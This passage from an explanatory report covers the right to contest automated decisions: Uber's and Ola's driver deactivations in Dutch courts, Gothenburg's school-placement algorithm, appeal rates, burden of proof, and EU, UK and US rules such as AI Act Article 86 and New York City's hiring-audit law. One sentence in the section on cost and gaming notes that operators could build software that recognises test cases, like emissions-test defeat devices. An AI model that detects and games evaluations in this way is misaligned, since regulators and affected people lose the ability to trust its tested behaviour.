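On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber, finding no proof that the review of three of the drivers was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The risk team in Krakow had not spoken to them. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also could not find figures on how often a conversation with a driver had led to a final decision.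 The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver in person before closing the account.

An interview is a weak test of whether a review is real, since the interviewer can listen and change nothing, but it gives the driver a chance to mention facts the software lacks. Because Uber claimed that people had made the decisions, the court held the lack of evidence against Uber. The court did not find that the Krakow team never thought about the files.

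The three drivers won a right to information. Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and the general weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Two other judgments on the same day covered how Uber sets pay and allocates rides, and the scores Ola uses to estimate the probability of fraud. Both companies argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The court said this did not justify withholding everything, because they could disclose part of the information.

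Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the duty to explain to decisions that software makes alone, since a score can be crucial even when a person has the last word. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch rulings, an operator can avoid explaining its software by adding real human review. This helps drivers if the reviewers correct mistakes, but leaves them worse off if even attentive reviewers trust a faulty score.

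In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the information they were due, although it had explained a third driver's dismissal well enough, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). Uber had mainly repeated its description of a human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, says the penalty was growing by €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 total covered 146 days. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information to protect its business model. Uber maintains that people reviewed the decisions, and says the April rulings concern only a few drivers whose accounts it closed between 2018 and 2020.

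The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million. It found that software alone had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings (CNIL's *Automated decisions*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says it will appeal. The fine may change how Uber treats future drivers, but it does not restore any driver's account.

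Fairwork (2026), which assesses working conditions on gig-work platforms, found that three of seven platforms in Poland could document an effective way for workers to appeal penalties and deactivation. It found no evidence that workers for Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt could reach human support within a reasonable time. The EU's Platform Work Directive also addresses decisions to penalise or deactivate workers.

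### School places in Gothenburg

In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools, and many ended up in unsuitable ones. The algorithm measured distance in a straight line, although a river divides the city. A school one kilometre away across the river can take much longer to reach than a school two kilometres away on the same bank.

The case went to court, where the city withheld the code. The parents' side was still expected to prove an error that only the code could show.

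A parent can use a map to prove that a child's journey to school is long, but not to find out why the city chose that school. A nearer school may have been full of children who lived even closer to it. To rule this out, the parent would need the city's rule and information about all the other children.

A right to test the system would have helped. A parent could have asked the city to rerun the allocation with her child at an address across the river, at the same straight-line distance from the school. If such changes of address never altered the result, the algorithm was probably ignoring the river. A computer could rerun the whole allocation for each test, which would be necessary because one child's place depends on everyone else's.

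In both Amsterdam and Gothenburg, the court lacked full information about how the decisions were made. Uber lost because it had to prove that people had played a real part, and the parents' side lost because it had to prove the fault. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the records stay closed, so an operator without that burden has good reason to keep them closed.

Correcting the error is also harder for school places than for benefits. A full school cannot admit a misplaced child unless another child leaves. If the city moves only the children whose parents complain, they may take the last free places and leave none for others who were equally misplaced. Repeating the allocation with real travel distances would treat all the children alike, but once term has started it would also move children who have settled in.

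### How many people appeal, and who they are

Most people do not challenge decisions. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit reports, which Stewart puts at 4% of the 200 million people who use credit. He estimates that two to five in every thousand people use their GDPR right to see the data an organisation holds on them. Both rates include many people with nothing to dispute. Medicare Advantage is a better comparison because its appeal rate is a share of refusals. About one in nine refusals leads to an appeal, which patients usually win.

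People with more resources also get further. In the finished court cases that Stewart reviewed, government agencies always had evidence about the system, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer had it in 23 of 32 cases. The gap is probably wider when people who never managed to bring a case are included.

The EU's Digital Services Act tries to make appeals easier for users of online platforms. Users can complain to the platform for free, and the platform must not use software alone to decide the complaint. They can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays that body's fee, and users pay little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide.

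This arrangement gives users a forum, a reviewer and a deadline at low cost. But the independent body's decision does not bind the platform, so a user can win and see nothing change. As with appeals against health insurers, a high success rate for users would not show that most of the platform's decisions are wrong.

### Whether appeals reach the people who need them

Critics say appeals mostly serve confident and well-advised people. Huang and Grote add that better-off people are better placed to use what they learn about a system to get a favourable result. Stewart accepts much of this. He points out that in American housing, trained testers, rather than people searching for a home, usually look for discrimination. He suggests standard tests that run on request, plain-language reports, and publicly funded experts for difficult cases. These would make it easier to contest a decision, but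 a person would still have to ask for them.

When an appeal exposes a faulty rule, the operator can rerun every past case without that rule and contact the people whose results change, even if they never appealed. This is easier with software than with caseworkers, because an agency that has kept the data can repeat the calculation overnight. Such automatic correction also addresses the complaint that appeals fix single cases and leave the system unchanged.

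An operator may refuse to do this unless someone forces it to, for example through a group action. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises its claim against Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for the company in seven European countries since December 2020. The foundation argues that Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides unlawfully, and wants the company to stop this and pay compensation.

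Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample lost an average of €7,508 a year, and that 66.7% in a British sample lost an average of £5,337. These figures are provisional and come from one side of a lawsuit. The foundation obtained the data through access requests, and the drivers involved may not be typical. The case does show how individual rights can support a collective claim, because many drivers' pay records may reveal a pattern in a pricing system that is hard to see in one driver's records. One difficulty is that about half of the drivers in the Dutch sample did not lose money and may not want the system to change.

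### Cost, gaming and the burden of proof

Stewart expects a right to test systems to be affordable, because American companies handle a credit dispute for $5 to $10. For 8 million disputes, that comes to $40–80 million a year, or at most 40 cents for each person who uses credit. But a reviewer who interviews the person and reads the whole file will cost far more than $10. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an operator cannot afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. That is reasonable for loans and benefits, where ignoring the cost of correcting mistakes makes the savings from automation look larger than they are. It is less convincing for small decisions, such as the ranking of a single post.

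People might also use their tests to learn how to cheat, and a limit of 50 tests would not protect a model as simple as the lender's scorecard. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Operators could cheat too, by building software that recognises test cases, much as some carmakers programmed engines to emit less during emissions tests. Regulators would need to run unannounced tests to catch this.

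Changing the burden of proof would have helped most in Gothenburg. Stewart would require operators to keep records for three years and would count missing records against them. One objection is that an agency that must prove every refusal correct will end up paying people who do not qualify. A more limited rule would avoid most of this by first requiring the affected person to give a specific reason for doubt, such as an absurd journey to school or a payslip that contradicts the file. The operator would then have to produce its records and justify the result.

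When the decision is an accusation, the operator should carry the burden of proof from the start. When fraud is rare, most fraud flags can be wrong, so a flag alone is reason to review a file but not to stop a benefit.

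## What the law now requires of automated decisions

The law already gives a refused applicant some of these things, but how much it gives depends on where she lives, what she applied for and whether a person took part in the decision. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, her main rights come from data protection law and cover both loans and jobs. In the United States, she has a strong right to reasons if a lender refuses her, but almost no right to them if an employer does, except in a few states and cities.

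Several newer rules exist on paper but do not help her yet:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the EU's AI Act begins to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to put the Platform Work Directive into national law |
| 1 January 2027 | California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions take effect |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin |
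| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

### Being told that software took part

Under the GDPR, an organization that collects someone's data must tell them if it will use the data for solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The UK has kept this duty. If a recruiter sees an automated score but makes the final choice, the employer may not have to mention the score.

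The AI Act will narrow this gap. Operators that use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, school admissions, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of health and life insurance. The list leaves out software that detects financial fraud. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk because of its purpose, whether or not a human is involved. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve each result.

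A vendor can still declare its own system exempt if it judges that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. It cannot exempt software that profiles people. The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

No general US federal law requires employers to tell applicants that software scored their applications. New York City has required this since July 2023, with at least ten business days' notice. California will require businesses to give notice before they use software in place of a person for important decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care or finance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that Colorado's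 new law will apply when software "materially influences" such a decision.

### Getting reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given Americans who are refused credit the right to learn the specific principal reasons. This right applies even when the lender uses a complex model. A lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision, and it can't explain a refusal simply by saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

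The reasons given to the applicant with 440 points might be her short time at her address or her missed payment. Under the official commentary on the rule, the lender may pick them by comparing her with applicants at or just above the threshold, or with all applicants. This choice can determine whether her address is listed first or left out, as the earlier comparisons with Ann and Beth showed. Either letter would be lawful, and neither would have to state how many points she needed.

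Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct false data. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the credit bureau that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed.

Employers have no general federal duty to explain a rejection. Some states have used their privacy laws to give people a right to an explanation. Since July 2026, Connecticut residents have been able to question a decision based on profiling and, where feasible, learn the reason for it and review the data. Minnesota's law also requires a company, where feasible, to tell a person what she could have done, or could do in future, to get a different result. But both laws leave out much of banking and generally do not cover job applicants, so they matter more in fields such as housing.

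In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling confirmed. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that applies even if a person made the decision. The operator must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

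### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of vendors and operators. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. A refused applicant could argue that she can already use Article 86, because the legislators could have delayed it too and did not.

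Two other provisions make that argument hard to sustain. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts companies that supply or use a high-risk system introduced before the new start date, which includes every system in use today, unless its design changes significantly on or after that date.

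*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that, in practice, Article 86 follows the delayed timetable. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list the article among the rules that authorities have enforced since August. Article 86 therefore probably gives nobody a usable right before 2 December 2027, although a court could disagree.

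The exemption for older systems may limit the right for much longer. According to the regulation's preamble, a vendor that lawfully sold one copy of a system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. For example, a vendor that sold its hiring software to one employer in November 2027 could sell the unchanged version to a hundred more in 2028. Most vendors update their software, but only a significant design change ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

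Enforcement is another weakness. In a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) point out that Article 86 is missing from the Act's list of breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Member states must still set some penalty for breaching it. The 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office fine companies for any breach, but only if it supervises the system itself.

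Wendehorst and Dorffner also discuss consumer conciliation, a cheap or free procedure that ends in a proposal either side can reject. In Austria it generally requires a contract between the two sides. A customer who already has a loan could use it to demand an explanation, but an applicant the bank refused has no contract and would probably have to go to court. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that Austria consider extending conciliation to such cases.

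### Reaching a human

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the SCHUFA ruling interpreted broadly, lets people in the EU demand human intervention in solely automated decisions and contest them. Freiesleben and colleagues quote the complaint that the regulation has "barely articulated" this right to contest. The regulation also sets no standard for the person who reviews the decision.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to list the cases in which operators may make automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. The cases would stay broadly the same, with one important change. A company can now automate a decision without consent or a special law only if this is necessary for a contract, and an applicant can object that it was not necessary because a person could have decided. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a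 person could have made the decision.

The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed this, but the governments' final position may differ from that early draft. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Negotiations with Parliament will start once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Article 22 stays as it is until the two agree on a new text.

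The UK has already made a larger change. Its version of Article 22 used to forbid solely automated decisions with serious effects, with the same exceptions as in the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on these decisions took effect in February 2026, operators may generally make them if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health. Operators must give the person information about the decision and let her state her view, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

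The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make further rules on what counts. The 95 refusals that one benefits office let stand unread, in the earlier example, would clearly count as solely automated. British law thus covers more decisions than a literal reading of "solely" would, but restricts them less than before. An employer that rejects applicants by software alone no longer has to show that a contract required it, and only has to offer a review afterwards.

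California requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, to analyse it along with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. These requirements cover two of the conditions for real review discussed earlier, information and power, but do not protect a reviewer whose manager punishes disagreement. An employer whose reviewers meet this standard is exempt from the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, applicants can sometimes opt out of the automated decision, although the employer can often offer a human appeal instead. Lenders are less affected, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law covers.

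The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as the Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam. It applies to decisions that software supports as well as those it makes. Only a human may close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

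These rules would have given the Uber drivers most of what they sought in court for years. But a directive binds governments, and workers normally cannot enforce it against a private company until their country passes a law implementing it. In countries that missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, drivers must still rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Having the system tested

Stewart proposes letting applicants run altered versions of their own cases through the software. None of these laws lets them do this. The laws rely on companies and regulators to do the testing.

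The AI Act will place the heaviest duties on vendors of high-risk systems. They will have to manage risks throughout each system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, and test its accuracy. They will also have to design each system so that people can oversee it, which includes helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Operators will have to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public bodies, lenders, and health and life insurers will also have to assess the effects on people's rights before they use certain systems.

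An affected person will benefit only indirectly. She can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, which can inspect the documents. Under the amended Act, equality bodies and similar organisations must also obtain a company's AI Act records through this authority, although they keep any powers they have under other laws. But several EU countries have not yet appointed authorities for some systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

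New York City has the longest experience with compulsory testing. An employer that uses hiring software covered by the city's law must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and race, and the employer publishes a summary. The law does not set a pass mark, so an employer may keep using software that recommends one group at half the rate of another as long as it publishes the figure, though it risks a discrimination lawsuit.

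Few employers appear to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover software only if it outweighs every other criterion, overrides human judgement or is the sole basis for the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software meets this test, and outsiders cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that ignores the law.

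The city's weak enforcement made this worse. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

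The auditors' cases are only potential breaches, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Relying on complaints was an especially poor choice for this law because an applicant who gets no notice does not know that software scored her. The employers that break the notice rule are therefore the least likely to face a complaint, and a regulator would have to inspect employers without waiting for complaints.

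### Colorado's retreat and federal pressure

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required developers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required operators to assess their systems every year. The state postponed the law until 30 June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect.

The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties of notice, record-keeping and human review, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a refused applicant cannot sue under it. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation. Holland & Knight (2026) point out a provision relevant to disputes such as the Workday case. It voids contract terms that would make one company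 pay for another's discriminatory use of such software, so a vendor cannot pass the cost of its own discrimination to the employers that bought its product.

Colorado replaced its earlier AI law under pressure from industry and the federal government. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the earlier law on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the replacement beyond 1 January 2027.

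The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In an executive order that December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. States may weaken their laws to avoid a lawsuit, even though an executive order cannot repeal them.

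### The arguments over delay

The EU's official reason for postponing its rules is that companies could not yet know how to comply. Standards bodies were still writing the technical standards, and a company that follows those standards can presume that it meets the law. Many countries had not set up their authorities either. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, keeping the original date would have raised costs sharply without good reason. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the technology industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

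The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the same deal for weakening key protections. Trade unions and civil society groups made a similar complaint about the wider package that includes the GDPR changes, and some called it the biggest setback for digital rights in the EU's history. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a middle view of the AI Act amendments, noting that they left the Act's core obligations intact.

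The case for delaying duties that depend on technical standards is convincing, because a vendor can't easily prove that its software is accurate enough if nobody has decided how to measure accuracy. But the legislators postponed whole sections of the Act, including the operator's duty to tell people that it used a high-risk system on them. An employer can tell applicants this in a rejection email without a technical standard. The EU could have started this duty in August 2026 and left the rest until December 2027, once the definition of a high-risk system applied. Applicants would then have known when to ask for the explanations that the GDPR already entitles them to.
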